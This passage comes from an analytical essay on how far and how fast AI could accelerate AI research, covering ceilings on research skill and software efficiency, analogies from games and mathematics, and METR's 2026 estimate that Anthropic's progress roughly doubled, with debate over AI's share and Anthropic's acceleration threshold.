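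Kokotajlo and Lifland's main evidence that human research skill isn't close to a limit is how widely it varies. The small survey of researcher quality put the best researchers at a leading company about three times above the median in research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median researcher there is at least three and possibly ten times above the median AI researcher worldwide, and the average person can't do AI research at all. The distribution seems to have a long upper tail. If human skill were close to a limit, the best researchers should be bunched together just below it.

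Better evidence on this point comes from outside AI. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews research on human expertise to see how far AI might surpass it. One study it cites followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people in the United States for decades and found that differences in ability still mattered within the top 1%.

| Group, by test scores when young | Earned a doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
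|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 1% | – | 1% |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | – | – | 19% |

The benefits of ability clearly don't level off within this range. But the figures measure how often people succeeded, not how much they achieved. Universities have few tenured posts, so a slightly better candidate may get the job every time, and a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in success. Small differences in ability may also lead to large differences in the computing power and pay that researchers get at AI companies.

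Kokotajlo and Lifland extend the human range upwards with a loose version of Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. By analogy, the best possible human researcher might be as far above today's best as today's best are above their ordinary colleagues. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, someone on them would have about ten times the research taste of anyone alive today.

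The rule's prediction depends on which median it starts from. The best researcher is about 3 times above the company median but 10 to 30 times above the worldwide median, so the rule could predict another factor of 3, 10 or 30. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own assumption that ability is lognormal also gives a figure below ten. If the best of 1,000 researchers is worth 3.25 median ones, the best of a billion, drawn from a million Earths, would be worth about 10 median ones, only three times as much as today's best. A tenfold lead would require a distribution with a longer tail than the lognormal.

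Lindy's law is imprecise even for leaves and pyramids. If we come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is a one in four chance that it will last more than three times as long as it already has, and the same chance that it will last less than a third as long. For a spread of 3.25 on a logarithmic scale, the middle half of the possibilities for further improvement runs from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 34. There is also no reason to think that today's best researchers are at a random point between the median and the limit. The rule does support the more modest conclusion that the limit is unlikely to be exactly at the level of today's best researchers.

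### Minds unlike human ones

If the best possible human is ten times better than today's best, other kinds of mind would have to supply a further factor of 100 to reach 1,000 times today's best. Salamon (2011) gave an early argument that they could. Research ability probably varies a lot even among humans, and developers can create and test variants of an AI much faster, from a larger range of possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that AI researchers could change a network's size, basic structure and way of learning, whereas human brains all have roughly the same design.

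However, we can't infer how good the best mind is from the size of the range, because the task can also limit performance. In noughts and crosses, for example, no mind can beat a careful child, since correct play guarantees at least a draw.

We do know of some ways to improve on the brain. Sotala lists several biological constraints on human intelligence:

- The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head.
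- Brain tissue needs a lot of energy.
- Neurons send signals slowly and somewhat unreliably.
- As a brain grows, wiring takes up an increasing share of its volume.

None of these has anything to do with how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits ran out at exactly the level human biology allows. Sotala also cites research suggesting that people can track only about three causes and six steps when they imagine how a situation will develop. Computer models can have tens of thousands of variables.

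But removing a constraint doesn't necessarily make a better researcher. Computers were faster than neurons for decades before they could do any research. Sotala also allows that the returns to intelligence may have been diminishing all along, but slowly enough that more intelligence was still worth having during human evolution. The biological evidence therefore suggests there is room for improvement above human level, but gives no basis for a figure like 1,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until he is out of his depth, then wonders how deep the water is miles from shore.

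### What perfect choices could gain

One argument for a lower ceiling is that choosing experiments well can only help so much. Suppose a company has 1,000 possible experiments that all cost the same, and one in 50 would lead to an improvement, with all improvements equally valuable. A researcher who picks at random needs 50 experiments on average to find an improvement, while one with perfect judgement needs only one. Judgement can therefore improve on random choice by a factor of at most 50. If the best humans already succeed with one experiment in ten, an AI can be at most ten times as good as they are at choosing among these experiments.

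The list also runs out of improvements. The perfect researcher finds them all in 20 experiments, while the random one would take about 950. To be 1,000 times as good as the random one, a researcher would need better ideas than the list contains, with improvements that are each 20 times as valuable or experiments that each use a twentieth of the resources.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess covers thinking of experiments as well as picking them, so it isn't limited to any particular list of experiments. But most tests of AI judgement so far, including Foster and colleagues' experiment, have measured skill at picking.

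Clever experimental design can achieve some of the same gain without judging which idea is best. Suppose exactly one of 50 proposed changes to a training method works. A researcher can apply 25 of them together, see whether the model improves, and then repeat the process with whichever half contains the good change. This takes about six experiments, compared with about 25 when testing the changes one by one. In practice, the saving is smaller because changes interfere with each other and a harmful one can hide the benefit of a good one.

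To do better than this, the AI has to know something about the results in advance. Some results may be impossible for any researcher to predict, such as whether a method that works on small models will still work on one a thousand times larger. If so, even the best possible AI would have to run the experiment.

### Limits on prediction and data

Sotala quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that limits on prediction also limit intelligence. Small errors grow the further ahead a forecast goes, and beyond some point more computing power doesn't help. If the error doubles every day, then halving the initial error through better measurement extends the forecast by one day, and cutting it to a thousandth extends the forecast by only about ten days.

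Sotala accepts that such limits exist but doesn't think humans are necessarily close to them. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. The limits can also move. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until scientists developed modern meteorological theory. AI researchers also have an advantage over weather forecasters because they can correct their errors as they go. They don't have to predict the tenth experiment in a series before seeing the results of the first nine.

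How good anyone can become at a task also depends on feedback. The research that Sotala reviews found expertise among weather forecasters and chess masters, who repeatedly face similar problems and soon learn whether they were right, but little among intelligence analysts and people who select job candidates, who may never learn whether they were right. AI research includes both kinds of task, since feedback comes within hours for a small experiment but slowly, if ever, for a research programme. The ceiling on practical skill may therefore be much higher for choosing small experiments than for setting a research direction.

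*Limits to Learning*, an essay on an online forum, argues more broadly that a lack of data limits every kind of intelligence. On this view, humans achieve more than chimpanzees mainly because they copy what earlier generations discovered by trial and error, not because individual humans are much cleverer. The essay poses a choice between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to all the research papers of the next fifty years. By the same argument, a superintelligent AI would have to wait for results from the world.

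This argument is most convincing for fields such as medicine, where real-world data comes in slowly. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so AI researchers can produce much of the data they need by running experiments. Forethought points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so better software can ease this limit, except for experiments close to the size of the largest models.

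The emphasis on culture also suggests an advantage for AI. If humans progress by accumulating the results of many people's trial and error, their progress is limited by how fast they can write and read. Many copies of an AI could share what they learn far more quickly. They would still need to run experiments, but each result would reach every researcher who could use it.

### How far software could improve on the same chips

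A chip limits how efficient software can become, however skilled the researchers are, so forecasting models include a maximum for software efficiency. The AI Futures Project explains that Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, both represent AI research as many separate tasks that AI gradually takes over. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the default maximum is 10,000 times today's efficiency in GATE and a trillion times (10¹²) in Davidson's model.

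In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that efficiency could improve by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ after AI has fully automated AI research. They convert this into years of normal progress using the recent growth rate of effective training compute, which is about tenfold a year.

| Assumed maximum | Improvement | Doublings | Years of normal progress |
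|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | 10⁴ | 13 | 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, low end | 10⁶ | 20 | 6 |
| Davidson, 2023 | 10¹² | 40 | 12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, high end | 10¹⁶ | 53 | 16 |

The tenfold yearly growth includes growth in computing power. By most estimates, software alone has improved more slowly, so at its past pace it would take longer to improve by the same amount. If software improved threefold each year, the 10,000-fold improvement in GATE would take 8.4 years and the trillionfold improvement would take 25.

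The estimates also start from different points. If software improved 100-fold before AI took over all the research, a maximum total improvement of 10,000-fold would leave only another 100-fold for the explosion, while the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range would still leave a millionfold.

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10,000 far too low. They think AI systems may still be less efficient than humans when they first automate AI research, and the brain itself has known inefficiencies. That is a reasonable argument for expecting substantial room for improvement, but it doesn't show whether the limit is closer to 10⁶ or 10¹⁶. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate involves "a fair amount of guesswork" and call the distance to the limit a massive remaining uncertainty.

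The larger figures can't be reductions in the computation needed to train the same model. Suppose a leading model takes 10²⁷ operations to train. A 10,000-fold reduction would leave 10²³ operations, which would take 1,000 H100 chips a little over a day at full speed. A trillionfold reduction would leave 10¹⁵, about one second on a single H100. A reduction of 10¹⁶ times would leave 10¹¹, roughly what a large model now needs to produce one word fragment.

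Such figures make more sense if they describe new abilities. An improvement of 10¹⁶ would then mean that today's algorithms need 10¹⁶ times as much computing power to match the new system. The same difference between measuring software progress "down" and "up" complicates estimates of past progress. A maximum efficiency gain is also hard to translate into a maximum level of research skill, because nobody knows what today's algorithms could do with that much computing power.

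How much the ceiling on software efficiency matters depends on whether each gain in research ability speeds up the next. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. If each later doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to Davidson's 2022 estimate, a 10,000-fold improvement and a trillionfold improvement both take about three and a half months. The ceiling then determines how far the explosion goes but has almost no effect on how long it lasts. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the last, a 10,000-fold improvement takes over four years and a trillionfold improvement about 600 years. A company without new chips would then never get near the higher ceiling, so the ceiling's exact level would hardly matter.

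These calculations hold the ratio between doublings constant right up to the limit, but improvements would probably become harder to find as software approached the limit, so progress would slow gradually instead of stopping suddenly. Davidson and Houlden use a simulation to combine uncertainty about the distance to the limit, the initial speed-up and the returns to research. They give about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year or less, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten years of progress into that time.

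### Discoveries that humans would never make

Software uplift compares AI with humans working alone. If humans would never make a discovery, there is no finite human time to compare with, so the uplift is infinite or undefined. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that an uplift of a million can stand for what a mixture "averages out" to, perhaps 1,000 in some areas, much higher in others and infinite in the rest. An ordinary average would be infinite if the uplift were infinite in even 1% of areas. The harmonic mean, which is based on the average fraction of human research time that AI needs, stays finite. But with an uplift of 1,000 in some areas and infinite uplift in all others, it would reach a million only if humans could never make the discoveries in 999 of every 1,000 areas.

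Uplift can also rise while progress is slowing. Suppose human researchers alone could make software 10,000 times as efficient before they ran out of ideas, and AI has just passed that point. The uplift is now infinite, even if the AI needs ten years to double efficiency again. A very high uplift might show only that humans have reached their limit.

The figure of a million is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI would improve in 2035. To avoid the problem, researchers can compare AI with humans on tasks that humans can complete, as *TasteVal* does, but this leaves out the discoveries that matter most for the higher tiers. They could also compare each AI with an earlier one by estimating how long last year's model would have needed to make this year's improvements. That comparison is more useful for tracking a feedback loop, but it would fail in the same way if the older model could never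 have made those improvements.

### What chess and Go can show

People had studied chess and Go intensively for centuries before computers surpassed the best human players, but they had not come close to the limit of how well the games can be played. AlphaGo Zero, an AI that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed all that accumulated human experience within days. An earlier version, AlphaGo, played moves against the champion Lee Sedol that professionals watching the match considered creative and new. Nobody could have worked out how much room for improvement remained by comparing strong human players with average ones.

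But the rules of both games are completely known. As Sotala notes, an AI can simulate the games perfectly, so it can play as many as its computing power allows and always learn who won. *Limits to Learning* argues that this supply of data explains the rapid rise in Go, and that no such supply exists for the world as a whole.

AI research is somewhere in between. An AI can find out exactly how a training method performs by trying it, but one trial may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, whereas a game of Go takes almost no computation. The games show that the best possible performance can be far above the best human performance, but not that an AI could reach it with a limited number of experiments.

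### Mathematics and the right questions

Mathematics is a closer comparison because it requires new ideas, but a computer can easily check a formal proof. In his 2016 review, Sotala suggested that AI might eventually become superhuman at mathematics by combining theorem provers, which check whether steps are valid, with an intuition for which steps are worth taking.

The events of 2026 support him. According to *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (Ord, 2026), AI systems proved a series of minor conjectures early in the year, disproved the well-known unit distance conjecture in May, and produced ten more significant proofs in August. *Live from ICM 2026* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) also credits AI systems with spotting connections between distant fields.

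In his unit distance conjecture of 1946, Paul Erdős suggested that even the best arrangement of *n* points on a plane would contain only slightly more than *n* pairs exactly one unit apart. Kucharski explains in *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* that an OpenAI model found arrangements with far more. The mathematician Tim Gowers said that if a human had submitted the resulting paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended accepting it without hesitation. In the autumn, AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

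These results are strong evidence that the best humans were not close to the limit at proving theorems, but we can't use them to calculate how many times better AI is. Mathematicians had failed to settle the unit distance conjecture for 80 years. Without AI, they might have settled it the following year or never, and the uplift would be very different in each case.

Ord cautions that proof is only one part of mathematics. More statements fit on a single line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still never reach the unit distance problem by working through all of these statements. Someone has to find the few questions worth asking while skipping nearly all the others. Likewise, in AI research, a perfect method for judging experiments would be of little use if nobody could think of good ones.

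Ord roughly quantifies how much the choice of question can contribute to a result. A yes-or-no question already contains all the information in the finished theorem except one bit, the answer. This doesn't measure how hard each part is, since finding that bit may take a century.

Ord considers new fields of mathematics, such as probability theory, more important still, because they let people ask questions that nobody could previously express. He finds very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this kind of work. There is no good test of it, and so no obvious way to train AI for it. Feedback can also be extremely slow. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, discussed in an interview how it can take a century to verify a conceptual breakthrough. Ord accepts that AI may acquire these abilities very quickly. He is more sceptical about the feedback loop as a whole,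 and told Wiblin (2026) in July that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or open new fields. He also thinks these abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, and often value a conjecture mainly for the theory developed to prove it. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and Patel argues that the progress of the past fifteen years needed little new theory. Working through a long list of well-specified problems would be very valuable to these companies.

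Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. He reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen that attention, its central component, was a good way to pass information across long sequences. Patel expects AI to be very good at finding such combinations of existing ideas, because it is persistent and can draw on many neighbouring fields.

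If Patel is right, AI could speed up research a great deal before it learns to ask better questions. This bears more on how soon the uplift becomes large than on where the improvement stops. AI could run out of known ideas to combine, just as the list of 1,000 experiments runs out, and someone had to come up with attention before anyone could build the transformer on it. Finding the transformer two years earlier would have been a large gain, but far less than a thousandfold one.

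Ord's example from the history of mathematics, on the other hand, suggests that the ceiling is high. He argues that someone could have explained the key ideas of higher-dimensional, curved and fractal geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, with figures drawn in the sand, yet nobody found them for another two thousand years. If AI research has similarly simple ideas that everyone has missed, an AI that could find them might surpass the best humans by far more than the differences between human researchers would suggest, though no test has yet shown that an AI can find such ideas.

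## How much AI is speeding up AI research today

How much AI helps AI researchers today is easier to study than the ceiling on its abilities, which nobody can observe yet and which is estimated mostly by analogy. In the most detailed study so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, and thinks AI is probably the main reason.

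### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's evaluators were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, working the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their scores. METR could date each of these models by the day most employees began using it.

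The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number *a* describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Analysts choose the values that best fit all the scores at once, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. On this curve, a rise from 90% to 99% represents a slightly larger gain in capability than a rise from 50% to 90%. Once models get nearly everything right, their capability estimates therefore depend on very small differences in score. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to that point.

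METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the recent rate, Anthropic makes in one year the progress that used to take roughly two. An online comment, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. On Epoch's original index, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. If the same is true of Anthropic's version, effective compute used to double about 3.4 times a year, which is roughly tenfold growth, and now doubles about 6.4 times a year, which is almost 90-fold growth.

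The interval understates the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

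METR based its overall judgement of "around twice" on benchmarks and other evidence. The team was not unanimous and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

It is also unclear whether progress has become permanently faster or Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support a single jump, but the unreleased ones make that much less plausible and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Both may have happened, since dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits METR's data quite well.

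### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role in the acceleration and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

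Readers can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing this material might not settle the question, since METR also says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

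METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future for criticising the redactions.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025, so its speedup may simply be a late version of OpenAI's.

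This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. If reinforcement learning caused a single change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at a steady rate, whereas if AI assistance is the cause, they should rise faster and faster as the assistants improve, and OpenAI should speed up a second time.

Pretraining loss could also help separate the two explanations. It measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning could not explain a faster improvement in loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, after OpenAI had published its own, and loss has fallen over time at both companies. However, loss also falls when a company trains with more computing power, so a fair test would have to subtract that effect.

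### Working backwards from a doubled pace

If AI has roughly doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the size of that speedup.

For AI alone to double the overall pace, software has to advance about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it. To estimate the labour required, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so the speed of software progress grows with the square root of labour. Making software advance 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour. With Greenblatt's exponents, which give labour slightly more weight, it takes 3.5 to 7.4 times the labour.

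That labour uplift is enough only at the start. Faster researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner, and the human staff is not growing any faster to make up for it, so AI has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at the new speed. Cotra thinks the labour uplift needed by now may be about 10, though much higher or lower figures are plausible.

In Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, research inputs and software efficiency each triple every year. At twice that speed, software would improve ninefold a year, and research inputs would have to grow ninefold too. Hiring and new chips provide a factor of three, so AI would have to provide the other factor of three. If AI's whole contribution came from labour, the labour uplift needed would rise from 4 to 12 in six months. At three times the original speed, it would rise from 9 to 81, which is hard to believe. If software did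 advance that fast, either ideas get harder to find more slowly than the figures imply, or labour was not the only input that grew faster.

Cotra points out that a factor of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls in October, their average answer was that the company's best internal model made them work about 12 times faster. Brinsa notes that they voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave the answers little weight because staff had not thought about them carefully.

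People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in value. In METR's survey from earlier in 2026, the median reported gain was threefold in speed but 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on the question. If the same ratio applied at Anthropic, the 12 would fall to between 6 and 8. That is within Cotra's range for the start of the acceleration, but below the 10 needed now.

Greenblatt had expected much less. Earlier in the year, writing for Redwood Research, he considered even a fourfold labour uplift at Anthropic very unlikely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

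### Surveys and lines of code

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic used the survey to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey was little evidence of the level of risk because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing may have influenced the results. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

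METR also objected more broadly that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

The February survey was supposed to show that AI could not yet do the job, while the October polls suggest that it helps enormously. Both have the same problems, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the survey and trust the polls.

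The amount of code people write is a more objective measure but harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies a labour uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, under all the standard economic models he tried. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

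### Whether to credit AI or computing power

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that growth in experiment compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Faster researchers make each chip more valuable, so Anthropic had a strong reason to add chips in proportion.

In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and experiment compute both grow by a factor of *K*, progress speeds up by

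K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Labour contributes 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, and compute contributes 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same ratio gives 44% for AI and 36% for extra compute, with the remaining 20% still due to other factors.

This result depends on the price of extra compute. Growing compute in proportion to labour is the best choice only if each additional chip costs the same as the last. But a company that wants more experiment compute must buy it at short notice, or take it from model training or customers, so each additional chip probably costs more. With the same formula, AI's share returns to half if that cost rises by just 15% with each doubling of experiment compute. If the cost doubles each time, AI's share is 62%. Greenblatt's higher labour exponent of 0.7 gives AI 56% even at a constant price. Experiment compute may well have contributed a lot, but plausible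 changes to these assumptions raise AI's share to half or more.

The two accounts also conflict less than they appear to. Suppose Anthropic added the chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive. Then AI caused the full 80%, because without it the company would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips. Tadepalli's 44% counts only labour's direct contribution. The 80% figure is the better guide to what would happen if Anthropic lost its AI assistants, and the 44% figure is the better guide to what would happen if it could not add any more chips. Tadepalli therefore sees the result as a reason for regulators to restrict research compute.

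If Tadepalli is right, Cotra's estimate of the labour uplift is too high. When experiment compute grows as much as labour, a labour uplift of only 2 to 3, rather than 4 to 9, is initially enough to make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast. With a fixed stock of chips, the same AI assistance would have sped up software progress by only 1.5 to 1.8 times. The doubled pace would then be weaker evidence for a software intelligence explosion, which has to happen without new chips.

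Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding doesn't show which account is right, because a company that keeps adding chips may not run into a bottleneck either.

Anthropic's records could settle much of the disagreement. Tadepalli argues from what the company had reason to do, so the argument fails if experiment compute grew no faster after October 2025 than before. METR had planned to check the related question of how compute was divided between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed that companies report how they allocate compute. To settle this disagreement, the reports would have to list experiment compute separately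 and include figures from before the acceleration.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The estimates also matter for Anthropic's own safety rules. The July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage risks from its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic reaches the threshold under two conditions:

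- It observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was a speedup by a factor of just under two, and the company considered it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

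METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

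METR's data don't quite establish that. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate in the past, while METR compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. A faster baseline would lower the 1.9 figure. AI also accounts for only 80% of the acceleration, which by itself would raise the pace to 1.7 times the baseline. But the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and it also counts progress that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen. The company could therefore meet the threshold before anyone could demonstrate a clear doubling.

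### What the companies report about their own agents

Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a human, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

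A 26% share accounts for only a small part of the labour uplift that Cotra infers. If Claude did 26% of the existing work and this took no human time, the staff could get through 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work as before. To reach an uplift of 4 or more, AI must also help a great deal with the tasks that humans lead, or do valuable work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

OpenAI published more detail in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI reports its main figures for tasks that researchers delegate to agents:

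| Time the task would take a human | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so not all of the improvement necessarily comes from better models.

Use of agents has grown quickly too. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents would have cost a customer $2,400, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Fortune (2026) reported a median of a little over $600 a day in computing costs in mid-August, though the two figures may not use the same prices. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, an elevenfold increase. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their typical daily peak.

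None of this shows how much more research got done. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same point about another OpenAI figure, 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. Several agents working at once can run for a combined 24.8 hours in a day, or 3.1 eight-hour workdays, without tripling anyone's output.

A survey of 101 people at OpenAI is more informative about the value of AI. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60% of the team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. The gain in speed per person would be smaller, because adding people is less useful than making the same people faster. Even 1.7 is far below the 12 from Anthropic's polls. Anthropic may have better agents or use them better, but the difference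 is probably also due to the question, because people have to think harder about what AI is worth when they imagine losing colleagues to keep it.

### Clear tasks and messy ones

All of METR's headline figures concern well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and results that can be graded. Press reports often left this out. For instance, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

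Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in ordinary research. Naam compares estimates of the longest task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times the figure Naam derives from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from Google's (about 9 minutes).

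The gap is large, but an 80% standard probably exaggerates it because researchers sometimes delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible, an objection Naam also discusses. If one task in four were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time and would miss the standard at every task length.

An agent can also be useful despite failing often. If a researcher needs ten minutes to describe a three-hour task and check the result, and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, each attempt saves more than an hour on average. Agents can therefore save researchers a lot of labour even if they reach 80% reliability only on short tasks, though this limit means they can't yet work alone for long.

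According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But these were still coding tasks, and Anthropic assessed the results itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the outside evaluator METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

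The systems in these studies are well below a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which could replace human researchers entirely. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Interviewees at OpenAI complained about the agents' research judgement and credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

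Data on teams of humans and AI can't show how well the AI would do alone. An assistant that codes perfectly but never has a good idea could make a human staff several times faster, yet would achieve little by itself. A somewhat worse coder with excellent judgement might speed up the same staff less, even though it would be much closer to a SAR.

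## When forecasters expect each tier

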